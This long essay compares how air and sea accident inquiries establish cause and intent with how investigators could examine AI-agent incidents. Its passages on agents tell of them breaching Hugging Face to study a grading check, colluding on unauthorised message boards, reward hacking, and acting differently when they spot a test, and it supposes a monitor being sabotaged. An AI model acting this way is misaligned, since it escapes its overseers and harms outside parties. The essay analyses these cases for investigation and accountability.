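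Readers of Ethiopia's report could easily have missed the dispute. The BEA had invoked its right under Annex 13 to have its comments appended. When the final report came out without the American comments, the NTSB took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing them itself on 27 December (NTSB, 2022). A month later, it published further comments on several findings, having had no chance to review new information in the final version (NTSB, 2023). The right to append a dissent was weaker in practice than on paper, but the NTSB had seen enough of the evidence to write a detailed dissent and could publish it on its own website.

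### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for incidents involving AI agents, adapted from methods for studying human error. It sorts the possible causes into three groups and lists the records that would help test each.

| Group | What it covers | Example | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software around the model | In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok made it raise a South African political topic in unrelated conversations | System prompt, logs of the surrounding software, documentation, change logs, code and other components |
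| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A customer service agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it looking up the order | The user's instructions, outside content the agent read, and the tools' versions, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | A model complies with a harmful request because somebody has encoded it in an unusual format | The written reasoning, outputs and actions |

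Transcripts are the most useful single record because they contain the agent's written reasoning, actions and time stamps, which bear on all three groups. Ezell and colleagues use the cognitive labels to describe faults observable in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. In their account, cognitive errors come last and are produced by system and contextual factors. An investigation that stopped at "the agent misunderstood the request" would therefore miss the factors that produced the error, much like an air investigation that stopped at "the pilot made a mistake".

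The labels still help investigators choose a remedy. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may be trying to escape oversight or may be confused, and these very different causes need very different fixes. Working out which explanation is right is called model forensics, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says this work must be neutral, as open to clearing a model as to incriminating it.

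It can be hard to tell which group a cause belongs to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated check on their answers. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) also notes that OpenAI never ran this check. In the online comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader said the agents had made the check up, which would be an error of understanding. Another replied that the public code of ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, does penalise answers obtained by an unintended route. If so, the agents reasoned sensibly from information that did not apply to OpenAI's version of the test, and the fault was contextual. The first reader accepted the correction.

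The framework gives too little attention to the people in charge. Two of the four levels in the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model are unsafe supervision and organisational influence. Their own framework has no obvious place for the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June to let the run continue. An investigator who used it as a checklist could describe the agent thoroughly and barely mention the company.

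### The trigger, the safeguards and the training

An inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour has to explain what triggered it in that particular run, why the safeguards did not stop it, and why training left the model with a tendency to behave that way across many situations. These explanations lead to different repairs and rest on different evidence, so investigators can get one right and know almost nothing about the others.

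The trigger is usually in the task and the agent's surroundings, and investigators can look for it in transcripts. To explain the safeguards, they also need alerts, access settings and interviews with staff. According to OpenAI, many research workloads shared one set of login details for the internal service where the agents left their messages. The agents could therefore set up their first message board without exploiting a security flaw.

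Claims about safeguards are often about what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI says that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. An outsider could check this fairly directly by running the recorded transcripts through those guardrails, without using the model that produced them. But detection alone would not have been enough, since the run continued after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

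It is also doubtful that stopping that one run would have prevented the breach. OpenAI says that the agents that built the new message board on 8 July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use, and that they reached the internet through a different flaw. Stopping the run might have helped only if it had led OpenAI to look for the wider problem.

### The rerun test

The most direct way to test a suspected trigger is to repeat the situation many times, change one condition, repeat it as many times again, and compare how often the agent misbehaves. Let p1 be the rate of misbehaviour with the condition present and p0 the rate without it. The probability of necessity, an idea formalised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the chance that a run that misbehaved with the condition present would not have done so without it. Under certain assumptions it equals

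(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose investigators suspect that an agent breaks into other systems because its task is impossible. It does so in 120 of 1,000 runs of the impossible task and in 30 of 1,000 runs of a solvable version. The formula gives (0.12 − 0.03) / 0.12, or 0.75, which means that about 90 of the 120 break-ins would not have happened if the task had been solvable.

The result depends on three assumptions:

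- Nothing else differs between the two sets of runs. If the solvable task is also shorter, the length may explain part of the gap.
- The condition never prevents a break-in that would otherwise have happened. If it sometimes does, the formula gives too low a figure. Suppose 10 of the 30 break-ins on the solvable task would not have occurred on the impossible one. Then only 20 of the 120 would have happened anyway, and the true probability is 0.83.
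- The reruns are close enough to the original incident for their rates to apply to it. Even then, 0.75 is an average over many runs, and the transcript of the actual incident may show that the impossible task mattered more or less in that case.

The score is not a share of the blame, because an event can need several conditions at once and their scores can add up to more than 1. If the same agent could never break in without a network connection, the connection would score 1 and the impossible task would still score 0.75. On flight 302, MCAS and the crew's response might both have scored highly, so Ethiopia and the BEA could not have used the formula to decide how to weight them.

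Chance also affects the result. With 1,000 runs on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.75 is about 0.63 to 0.83. With 100 runs on each side, and 12 break-ins against 3, the estimate is the same but the interval is about 0.14 to 0.93, which is too wide to support a public finding. Rare behaviour needs far more runs. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, investigators would need about 1.2 million runs to see it 120 times.

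This problem is worse when agents work together, because their runs are not independent. A thousand agents sharing one message board would count as roughly one run, so to repeat the Hugging Face breach properly, investigators would have to restart the whole group.

An imperfect copy of the original setting can raise the result, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the agent notices the reconstruction in half of the runs on each task, and behaves well in those runs, the break-in counts fall to 60 on the impossible task and 15 on the solvable one, and the result is still 0.75. If it notices only on the impossible task, again in half of the runs, the counts are 60 and 30 and the result drops to 0.5. A reconstruction that leaves out a temptation present in the original could remove most of the break-ins on the solvable task and raise the result. Investigators should therefore publish both rates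 and a description of the setting along with the final figure.

Nobody can measure either rate without the original model, and OpenAI had withdrawn the main model before METR's inquiry. Experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol would show only how that model behaves, and the difference between the two models may be what needs explaining. OpenAI says it encrypted the withdrawn model rather than deleting it, so a later inquiry might still be able to use it.

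Investigators who cannot rerun an incident can compare existing runs, but the comparison may not establish the cause. If agents that found a message board misbehaved more than agents that did not, the board may have encouraged them, or they may have found it because they were already searching harder for a way round their task. In a rerun, investigators can remove this doubt by choosing at random which agents have access to the board. This is the main advantage of reruns over reading old transcripts.

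### Causes in the training

A rerun can show that impossible tasks set off break-ins without showing why the model responds to them that way. For that, METR published a set of questions and experiments on 28 July 2026, which The Decoder summarised. The questions about root causes ask whether:

- investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it
- it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly
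- the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the root causes

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR recommends searching the training data for similar episodes. It also recommends ablation, which means removing part of the data, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. Ablation goes further than reruns by applying the but-for test to training. If a model retrained without the suspect episodes no longer breaks into other systems, those episodes were probably necessary for the behaviour.

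Ablation has the same weakness as the but-for test. If several parts of the training produced the same behavior, removing any one of them may change very little, and investigators could wrongly conclude that none of them was a cause. Training also involves chance, so investigators can't draw firm conclusions from one retrained model. Retraining is expensive, although investigators may be able to start from a saved version of the model and repeat only the last stage.

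OpenAI's records contain some possible causes. The company describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a method nobody intended, as a common problem in training and evaluations, and says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to exploit the internal service to get online. Four days later, another agent that was missing a protein database file left a note on that service asking other agents to upload it.

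If runs like these earned higher rewards, training would have strengthened the behaviour behind them. The model that drove the July attack had trained during this period, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. An investigator would need to know how the training process scored the runs in which agents used the board, and how a model trained without those runs behaves. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both lines of inquiry.

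### Finding the cause without seeing the training

Outsiders can find the cause of some incidents without the developer's training data, and developers who want to keep that data secret might use this as an argument. The Grok incident came from a change to the system prompt, and anyone who had the old and new versions could test the change without knowing how xAI had trained the model. Investigators can also explain many safeguard failures from settings, logs and interviews.

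The Hugging Face case shows how the argument can mislead. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a reader said ExploitGym was a significant cause in itself and wanted researchers to retire it. That view is reasonable from the July evidence alone. Agents in the test are told to hack, and a large share of the tasks have no legitimate solution. The vast majority of the agents in the attack, and perhaps all of them, had been working on ExploitGym.

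The May training runs weaken the case that ExploitGym was the cause. In those runs, a spreadsheet task unrelated to hacking led an agent to attack the same internal service. So agents did not need a hacking test to behave this way, although an impossible task may well have been important. Retiring ExploitGym would remove one trigger, but another impossible task would probably set off the behaviour again.

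At least one agent also refused. In reasoning quoted in the same comments, it called the activity malicious and concluded that it should stay away. The message board and the test made an attack much more likely but not inevitable for every agent, so a finding that named only the test would not explain why the agents responded differently.

Outsiders can narrow down the cause a good deal without reading any training data if the developer keeps earlier versions of the model and lets them test those versions. If a version from before 8 May rarely attacks other systems when its task is impossible, and one from late June often does, something in those weeks probably changed the model. That would partly answer METR's question about sudden emergence. Outsiders could also check whether retraining fixed the problem by measuring how often the retrained model attacks other systems. They would need to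 test it in new situations as well as the original one, because retraining may teach the model to avoid attacks only in the original situation.

Such tests cannot identify which training episodes or rewards produced the disposition. That requires searching the training records and, ideally, repeating part of the training. Even then the answer may be uncertain, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. An inquiry with no access to the training can still responsibly report that a disposition exists, what triggers it and roughly when it appeared. If it names the test as the root cause because that was the only part it could examine, other countries have good reason to doubt the finding.

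## How crash and ship inquiries have dealt with suspected deliberate acts

Investigators who know what made an aircraft dive may still have to ask whether someone did it deliberately. In the Ethiopian Airlines case, nobody suspected the crew of intending harm, so the three countries argued only about how much the crew's actions had contributed to the crash. When investigators suspect intent, they may end up accusing a dead pilot of mass murder, and the pilot's country has to decide whether to accept that conclusion.

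### From the act to its purpose

A finding of intent rests on several smaller findings, which need different evidence. Suppose an airliner loses both engines because its fuel switches went from "run" to "cutoff". To show that a pilot crashed it on purpose, investigators have to establish:

- the act: somebody moved the switches, and no fault had the same effect
- the actor: which person in the cockpit moved them
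- knowledge: that person knew which switches they were and what moving them would do
- purpose: that person wanted the aircraft to crash

Investigators can be right about the first of these and wrong about the rest. A tired pilot may reach for the wrong switch. A pilot may also cut off the fuel knowingly and for a good reason, because on some Boeing aircraft the procedure for restarting two failed engines begins with moving both fuel switches to cutoff.

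The flight data recorder helps most in establishing what was done, and the voice recorder in establishing who did it and what they knew. Establishing why they did it usually requires evidence from outside the aircraft. France's BEA had such evidence when it investigated the Germanwings crash in the Alps in March 2015, which killed 150 people. The co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He had briefly selected the same altitude on the previous flight that morning, and he had a history of severe depression. The BEA attributed the crash to the "deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot", who had decided to kill himself.

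### When investigators have to tell the security authorities

Annex 13 has no separate procedure for deliberate crashes. If investigators learn or suspect that unlawful interference was involved, the investigator-in-charge must immediately take steps to inform the aviation security authorities of the states concerned (5.11). ICAO's definition of unlawful interference includes destroying an aircraft in service, so it should cover a pilot who deliberately crashes the plane as well as a hijacker.

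This is only a duty to inform, so the safety investigators can continue their own investigation. Amendment 20 will make explicit that the lead state must still complete it. The investigators must also coordinate with the judicial authorities (5.10), because both may need the same recorder.

Under US law, the NTSB must give the FBI priority if the Attorney General decides, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that an intentional criminal act may have caused a crash. The NTSB can still continue its own work. By contrast, the marine code's definition of a casualty excludes deliberate acts intended to harm a ship, a person or the environment, so the code may no longer apply once investigators become convinced of such an act.

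These rules give safety investigators a defensible reason to leave motive to the police. If they can show that a pilot caused a dive, airlines can stop looking for a fault in their other aircraft. But motive can matter for prevention too. After the Germanwings crash, the BEA recommended clearer rules on when doctors should warn the authorities about a pilot's illness. That recommendation would have been hard to justify without knowing why the co-pilot acted.

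### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. It crashed in international waters, so Egypt, where the plane was registered, had the right to lead the investigation. Egypt delegated it to the NTSB within a day.

According to the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), the flight carried two crews, and the relief first officer took over the right-hand seat much earlier than usual. The captain left the cockpit about a minute and a half before the dive. The relief first officer then said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God", a phrase he said eleven times in all. About a minute after he first said it, the autopilot disconnected, the throttles went to idle, and the elevators (hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft up or down) pushed the nose down. The captain returned 12 seconds into the dive and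 repeatedly asked what was happening, but got no answer. The left and right elevators then began to move in opposite directions, and the levers that supply fuel to the engines went to cutoff. The captain asked whether the relief first officer had shut down the engines, and kept telling him, "pull with me".

To establish whether the dive was deliberate, the NTSB first looked for a mechanical failure that could explain it. It rejected all but four possibilities early on, and each of those four required two failures at once. Three would have forced the damaged elevator about 6 degrees nose-down and held it there. But the recorder showed an initial movement of only about 3.6 degrees, and both elevators moved back towards nose-up once the captain had returned. The fourth, a jammed and broken control cable, matched the data for only a few seconds. Pilots who tried these failures in a simulator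 consistently regained control.

The NTSB relied mainly on the voice recording to identify who had acted. A laboratory found no speech in the last two minutes from anyone except the captain and the relief first officer. The throttles had moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, so somebody must have pulled them back by hand, and the captain was out of the cockpit at the time.

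The evidence that the relief first officer knew what was happening came from his behaviour. He was a former chief flight instructor with 5,191 hours on the 767, yet he did not exclaim, call for help or try to raise the nose. His voice showed no significant rise in stress, while the pitch of the captain's voice rose by about 65 per cent. The NTSB considered this behaviour inconsistent with that of a pilot responding to an unexpected fault.

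The NTSB considered possible reasons for the relief first officer's actions but "did not reach a conclusion regarding the intent of or motivation for his actions". In its statement of probable cause, it cited "the relief first officer's flight control inputs" and added, "The reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." The statement does not use the words "deliberate" or "suicide". The phrase he repeated, which had struck the public most, turned out to be weak evidence of purpose. Translators first gave it as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell, but Egyptian officials explained that people use it every day to ask for help with whatever they are doing.

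### Egypt's dissent

The NTSB attached Egypt's response to the NTSB report, so readers could see Egypt's objections, whereas Ethiopia's report on flight 302 first appeared without the objections to it. In its *Report of Investigation of Accident*, the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority concluded that the relief first officer "did not deliberately dive the airplane into the ocean". It pointed to a psychiatrist's evaluation and the lack of any known motive. It also said the FBI had looked into his background and found no evidence of a criminal act.

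Egypt's mechanical case rested mainly on broken rivets in the linkages that move the right elevator, and a broken pin in one of its hydraulic actuators. The NTSB thought the rivets had probably broken on impact or during recovery from the sea. Egypt raised the matter with the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ordered inspections of these linkages on other 767s. Airlines therefore had a real safety problem, but that does not show that it caused this crash. Egypt's own conclusion, quoted by the aviation journalist Learmount, was that a failure of two actuators could not be confirmed but "must be considered as a plausible cause of the accident".

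Egypt also objected that Boeing had no validated data for the 767 above 91 per cent of the speed of sound, while the aircraft had reached about 99 per cent. The NTSB replied that the aircraft first pitched nose-down below that limit, and that the data would have to be wrong by about 79 per cent to make the failure scenarios fit. This is a good answer for the start of the dive but a weaker one for the moment when the elevators split, because the NTSB relied there on Boeing's assurance that the air flow could hardly have moved them.

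One of Egypt's theories was that the relief first officer did put the aircraft into its dive, but to avoid colliding with an unknown object. Egypt made 18 requests for American radar data to test this, and says that the United States refused eight because the data were classified. The NTSB and the FAA called the suspicious radar returns clutter. The theory is hard to reconcile with the voice recording, since a pilot avoiding a collision would have had good reason to tell the captain and no reason to shut down the engines. But because the United States refused to share the classified data, nobody outside the American government could settle the question.

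According to Learmount, the two sides' interpretations agreed only on the path the aircraft had flown.

### SilkAir 185

Indonesian investigators had much less evidence after a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore crashed on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. The aircraft broke into small pieces in and around a river in Sumatra. Both flight recorders had stopped recording before the dive began.

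Indonesia led the investigation as State of Occurrence. The final report by its National Transportation Safety Committee, *SilkAir Flight MI 185* (2000), is dated almost three years after the crash. The committee could not find out why the aircraft had left its cruising altitude or why the recorders had stopped. It concluded that its technical work had "yielded no evidence to explain the cause of the accident" (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2001).

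The NTSB, which had taken part because the aircraft was American, disagreed in a letter dated three days before the report. Its main conclusions, reproduced by the accident database Aviation Safety Network, were that no mechanical failure had contributed and that "the accident can be explained by intentional pilot action". The NTSB argued that the flight path fitted sustained manual nose-down inputs and that the captain was more likely than the first officer to have made them. ABC News' *SilkAir Crash Was Probably Intentional* reported that the NTSB also thought that somebody had intentionally disconnected the voice recorder and that the crew could have recovered from the dive but did not try.

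The head of the Indonesian committee, Oetarjo Diran, replied, "I cannot prove that assumption", according to CBS News. He said the committee did not have the data to support it.

Press reports made the Indonesian investigators and the NTSB sound more certain than they were. ABC News wrote that the Indonesians had ruled out suicide, although they had only failed to find a cause. FlightGlobal described intentional action as the NTSB's "most probable cause", but the NTSB had said only that such action could explain the accident. The difference matters because more than one explanation can fit all the known facts. The NTSB had a good argument that no known fault matched the flight path, but both recorders had stopped, so it had no record of voices or control movements during the dive. Those recordings had been its best evidence against the EgyptAir pilot.

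According to a Singapore High Court judgment published on eLitigation, Singapore's accredited representative went to the police in August 1999, after the Indonesian committee had commented on the case. Singapore's detectives found no evidence that any crew member had suicidal tendencies or a motive to crash the aircraft. This weakens the case for suicide, but it doesn't show that a fault caused the dive, because a crew member may have had reasons that investigators never discovered.

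### Fuel switches in China and India

China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, crashed almost vertically into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing 132 people. China's civil aviation regulator published a summary of its preliminary report the next month but gave no cause. More than four years after the crash, the regulator had not released a final report, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

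The most detailed official evidence came from the United States. Chinese investigators had sent the recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, and in May 2026 the NTSB released its report on the data in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the television station KEYT. Annex 13 forbids participants to reveal findings without the lead state's consent, but American law allows the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation two years after an accident, even if the lead state has published nothing. Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, a post on a trade blog, describes the report as 33 pages long and credits it to four NTSB engineers and six people from the Chinese regulator.

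Both fuel switches on the China Eastern aircraft moved to cutoff while it was cruising at 29,000 feet. The aircraft then dived and rolled through at least one full turn. John Cox, a safety consultant, thought it likely that someone had moved the switches deliberately, since they lock in place and a pilot must pull them out before moving them, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* (Chen and Broderick) reports that the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

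These data are strong evidence that someone moved the switches, and fairly strong evidence that whoever did it knew the effect, since nobody has suggested a normal reason to shut down both engines in cruise. They don't show who it was. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "a pilot or pilots" had moved the switches. The voice recorder also survived and might identify the person, but neither agency has released the recording. The flight data stopped at 26,000 feet, so they don't cover the rest of the descent.

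Experts still disagree about the act itself in the Air India case. Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. It killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026). India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found in its preliminary report that the two fuel switches had moved to cutoff one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify which pilot was speaking in each case. Somebody moved the switches back to run about ten seconds later, too late to save the aircraft.

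The exchange can support opposite conclusions. One pilot may have moved the switches and lied about it, or moved them without realising. It is also possible that the pilot told the truth and an electrical fault sent the same signal. A recorder that stores a switch's position as an electronic signal cannot always show whether someone moved the switch or a fault produced the signal, so investigators have to examine the hardware.

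Much of that work takes place at American companies. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) reported that the engine maker GE Aerospace was still analysing the engines a year after the crash. *Air India Crash* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, says that the thrust control module, the cockpit unit that holds the switches, had gone to its manufacturer's premises in Seattle, and that tests found nothing wrong with the locking mechanism of the crashed aircraft's fuel switch. However, The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) says that the tested switch came from another aircraft, whose pilot had reported a defect on a flight from London to Bengaluru in February 2026. The New Indian Express is probably right, because it explains why Boeing tested that switch, and the crashed aircraft's module was still being inspected.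 If so, the test does not show whether the crashed aircraft's switches were sound.

The main objections come from within India. A law student, a campaign group and the dead captain's father asked the Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation. According to Jain's *Air India Crash* (2026), the Federation of Indian Pilots wanted the AAIB to consider an American firm's findings, and the court asked the government to let the federation submit its material. By then the AAIB had run four simulations at one petitioner's request, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026).

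The AAIB refused to give the cockpit recordings to an outside committee, citing an "absolute statutory prohibition", according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The AAIB argued that the inquiry was already international because the states of the airline, designer and manufacturer have defined rights in it. Those states can check the technical work, but none of them represents the pilots, who are most likely to be blamed.

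Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reported in May that investigators of the Air India crash increasingly regarded deliberate pilot action as the probable cause. The AAIB has published no such finding. The government told the court in July that it would submit a draft report in a sealed cover in October. On 18 November it still described the investigation as nearly complete and opposed a separate inquiry, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). Mehta, in *Air India AI 171 Crash*, reports that the government asked for another two to three weeks. The final report does not appear to have come out by early December.

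### The Yi Peng 3

On 17 and 18 November 2024, the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese-flagged cargo ship, damaged two data cables in the Baltic Sea, one between Finland and Germany and one between Sweden and Lithuania. It dragged its port anchor for 180 nautical miles over a day and a half, according to *Swedish report finds no evidence*, an Associated Press story published by iNFOnews.

The damage happened in Sweden's economic zone, outside its territorial sea, so China kept jurisdiction over the ship. The ship anchored in international waters for five weeks, and investigators from Sweden, Finland, Germany and Denmark went on board. China led the investigation, and Sweden was an observer. The Chinese authorities did not allow a criminal investigation on board or let the visiting investigators record interviews, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate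 cable damage* (2025). Sweden's accident investigation authority (SHK) complained that its investigators had worked under time pressure.

In April 2025, SHK published its conclusion that it "cannot be determined with certainty whether a Chinese ship intentionally damaged data cables" (translation from Insurance Journal, 2025). The Associated Press reported in its headline that Sweden had found no evidence of intent, while The Record headlined its article on the same report *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break*. Both headlines are defensible, but someone who read only one would probably misunderstand what SHK knew.

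SHK could not say whether somebody had released the anchor or it had come loose by accident. The length of the drag is better evidence that the crew knew the anchor was down than that they meant to damage the cables. One expert told Lloyd's List (2025) that it was "highly implausible" for a crew not to notice a lowered anchor for a day and a half. If the anchor fell by accident and the crew noticed but sailed on, they may have knowingly damaged at least the second cable, even if they never set out to damage either. To distinguish that from sabotage, investigators would want the crew's private accounts, the ship's communications and any orders from ashore. The German broadcaster DW noted that another investigation was still under way.

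### Where each inquiry stopped

| Inquiry | Act | Actor | Knowledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990, NTSB | Control inputs by hand | Relief first officer | Behaviour did not fit a surprised pilot | No conclusion |
| EgyptAir 990, Egypt | Mechanical failure plausible | Disputed | Disputed | Denied any deliberate crash |
| SilkAir 185, Indonesia | No finding | No finding | No finding | No finding |
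| SilkAir 185, NTSB comments | Control inputs by hand | More likely the captain | "Intentional" | No motive given |
| China Eastern 5735, data released by the NTSB | Both fuel switches moved | Not identified | No finding | No finding |
| Air India 171, preliminary report | Both switches went to cutoff | Not identified | No finding | No finding |
| Yi Peng 3, SHK | Anchor damaged the cables, perhaps by accident | Not identified | No finding | Could not be determined |

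None of these inquiries established a purpose, and only the NTSB, in the EgyptAir and SilkAir cases, named a likely actor.

### National interest or too little evidence

A common explanation for the disagreements is that investigators protect their own countries. This fits the EgyptAir case well, since the NTSB cleared an American-built aircraft and Egyptian investigators cleared a pilot of their state airline.

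The explanation fits other cases less well. In 1999 the NTSB had blamed a jammed rudder valve for the crash of another Boeing 737, USAir flight 427, so it was evidently willing to find fault with the model that SilkAir flew. Singapore's representative asked the police to investigate the SilkAir crew, even though they worked for his own country's airline. Indonesia had neither built nor operated the aircraft, so the lack of data more naturally explains why it reached no finding. Sweden had an obvious reason to blame the Yi Peng 3, and some politicians had already called the damage sabotage, but SHK declined to call it that.

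Investigators disagreed for reasons beyond a lack of evidence. In the EgyptAir case they had both recorders and much of the wreckage, which should have brought them closest to agreement, but they ended up as far apart as any. Missing evidence can explain why the NTSB said nothing about motive, but not why Egypt was certain that the pilot had not acted deliberately while admitting that it could not establish what had happened. National interest and anger at the NTSB probably both contributed. According to Egypt, NTSB officials had leaked a mistranslated recording within two days of recovering it.

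A shortage of evidence also cannot explain China's silence about flight 5735, because Chinese staff helped to read the recorders. China has not published its reason, so outsiders can only guess, but China Eastern is a state-owned airline and the available data point towards its pilots.

National interest seems to have most clearly affected who could see the evidence. The United States kept radar data from Egypt, and China limited what Swedish investigators could do on the ship. SHK was genuinely uncertain, partly because of China's restrictions. A government or company that controls the evidence does not need to influence the investigators' judgement, because even honest investigators may have to report that they could not determine intent.

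## Whether intent can be established for an AI system

It is unclear whether an AI system can intend anything. Investigators could not establish what the EgyptAir pilot or the crew of the Yi Peng 3 intended, but nobody doubted that they were capable of intent. Investigators of an AI incident can still answer part of the question, because asking whether the incident was intended may refer to the intent of the person who instructed the system, the company that trained it, or the model.

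### Whose intent

| Question | Evidence | Does anyone need the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a user or attacker mean the harm? | The instructions, the web pages and files the agent read, account records | No |
| Did the developer mean it, or knowingly accept the risk? | Alerts, test results, internal messages, interviews with staff | No |
| Did the model pursue the harm as a goal, or as a means to one? | Transcripts, and reruns with one condition changed | For reruns, yes, but investigators can run it without holding its weights |

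No person asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, the agents were told to exploit one specified vulnerability and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. Some agents took orders from each other. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, as one of their reasons for joining.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, three days after agents had knocked out a shared internal service. Several of its researchers later told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If the people who approved the restart knew this, and realised that outsiders might suffer, a court might call the decision reckless. If they didn't know, the decision was careless at most. Investigators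 could settle this through emails and interviews, without access to the model.

### Two formal definitions

To ask whether the model itself meant to do harm, investigators need a definition of intention that does not depend on feelings or consciousness. Two groups of researchers have built one on the idea that an agent acting to bring about an outcome loses its reason to act if the outcome will happen anyway.

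Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent has a utility function u, which gives each possible result a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent chose action a, and REF(a) is a set of other actions it could have taken. It intended to affect the outcomes O if they belong to a set O′ for which

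E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O′ fixed as it would be under a)]

where the maximum runs over every a′ in REF(a), and no smaller set within O′ meets the same condition. E is the expected value, given what the agent believed. In words, once the outcomes in O′ are certain, some other action is at least as good.

Suppose the freight agent that cancelled other companies' bookings at the Kenyan port values getting its cargo aboard at 10 and the effort of breaking into the booking system at −1, and cares about nothing else. Breaking in is then worth 9 to it, and an ordinary booking request is worth 0 because the port is full. To find out what the agent intended, investigators can hold one outcome fixed at a time and check whether the ordinary request becomes worth at least 9.

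| Outcome that would happen anyway | Value of an ordinary request | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cargo gets aboard | 10 | Yes, as its goal |
| The vaccine shipment loses its place | 10, because there is now room | Yes, as a means |
| The vaccines spoil | 0, because the port is still full | No |

The condition about smaller sets keeps side effects from counting as intended. Fixing both the cargo and the spoiled vaccines would also remove the agent's reason to break in, but fixing the cargo is enough on its own. The larger set O′ handles agents with several goals. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people and wants both deaths equally. He would go ahead even if one of them were going to die anyway, so testing each death separately would suggest that he intended neither. Fixing both deaths together gives the correct result, that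 he intended both.

The result also depends on how investigators describe the events. If they treated the lost place and the spoiled vaccines as a single event, the agent would count as having intended the spoiling too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and two countries could easily disagree about that choice.

To identify the particular result an agent intended, they pick the best one it considered possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that an agent may then "intend" something it cannot influence. They imagine a recommendation algorithm that earns a reward when people watch, and earns the most when a user happens to fall asleep with the app on. Under the earlier definition, it intends people to watch only in that case. Ward and colleagues therefore tie intention to particular circumstances.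 An agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions) intentionally causes O if O belongs to a set Y for which some other policy π̂ satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π in circumstances W]

U is the agent's total utility, W includes the circumstances that actually arose, and Y and W must contain nothing unnecessary. An agent can then intend only what it believes its decision can change.

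Neither definition treats side effects that the agent foresaw but didn't want as intended, although criminal law often does. Ward and colleagues give the example of someone who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance on it, without wanting to kill the people aboard. By the same reasoning, a court might find intent if a freight agent knew the vaccines would spoil.

Investigators can't look up a model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a test based on behaviour. Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system adopts in situation M. Apart from the same conditions about unnecessary outcomes and circumstances, the system intends an outcome if

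Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome guaranteed)

Researchers tested GPT-4 for intent by changing a user's message. When the user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended the user to get help. The researchers did not need access to the model's weights.

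The test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the extra sentence changed more than the one outcome they wanted to hold fixed. They prove that the behavioural test matches their main definition for a system that always chooses optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but say it is unclear how closely language models fit that description.

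### The view that AI systems have no intentions

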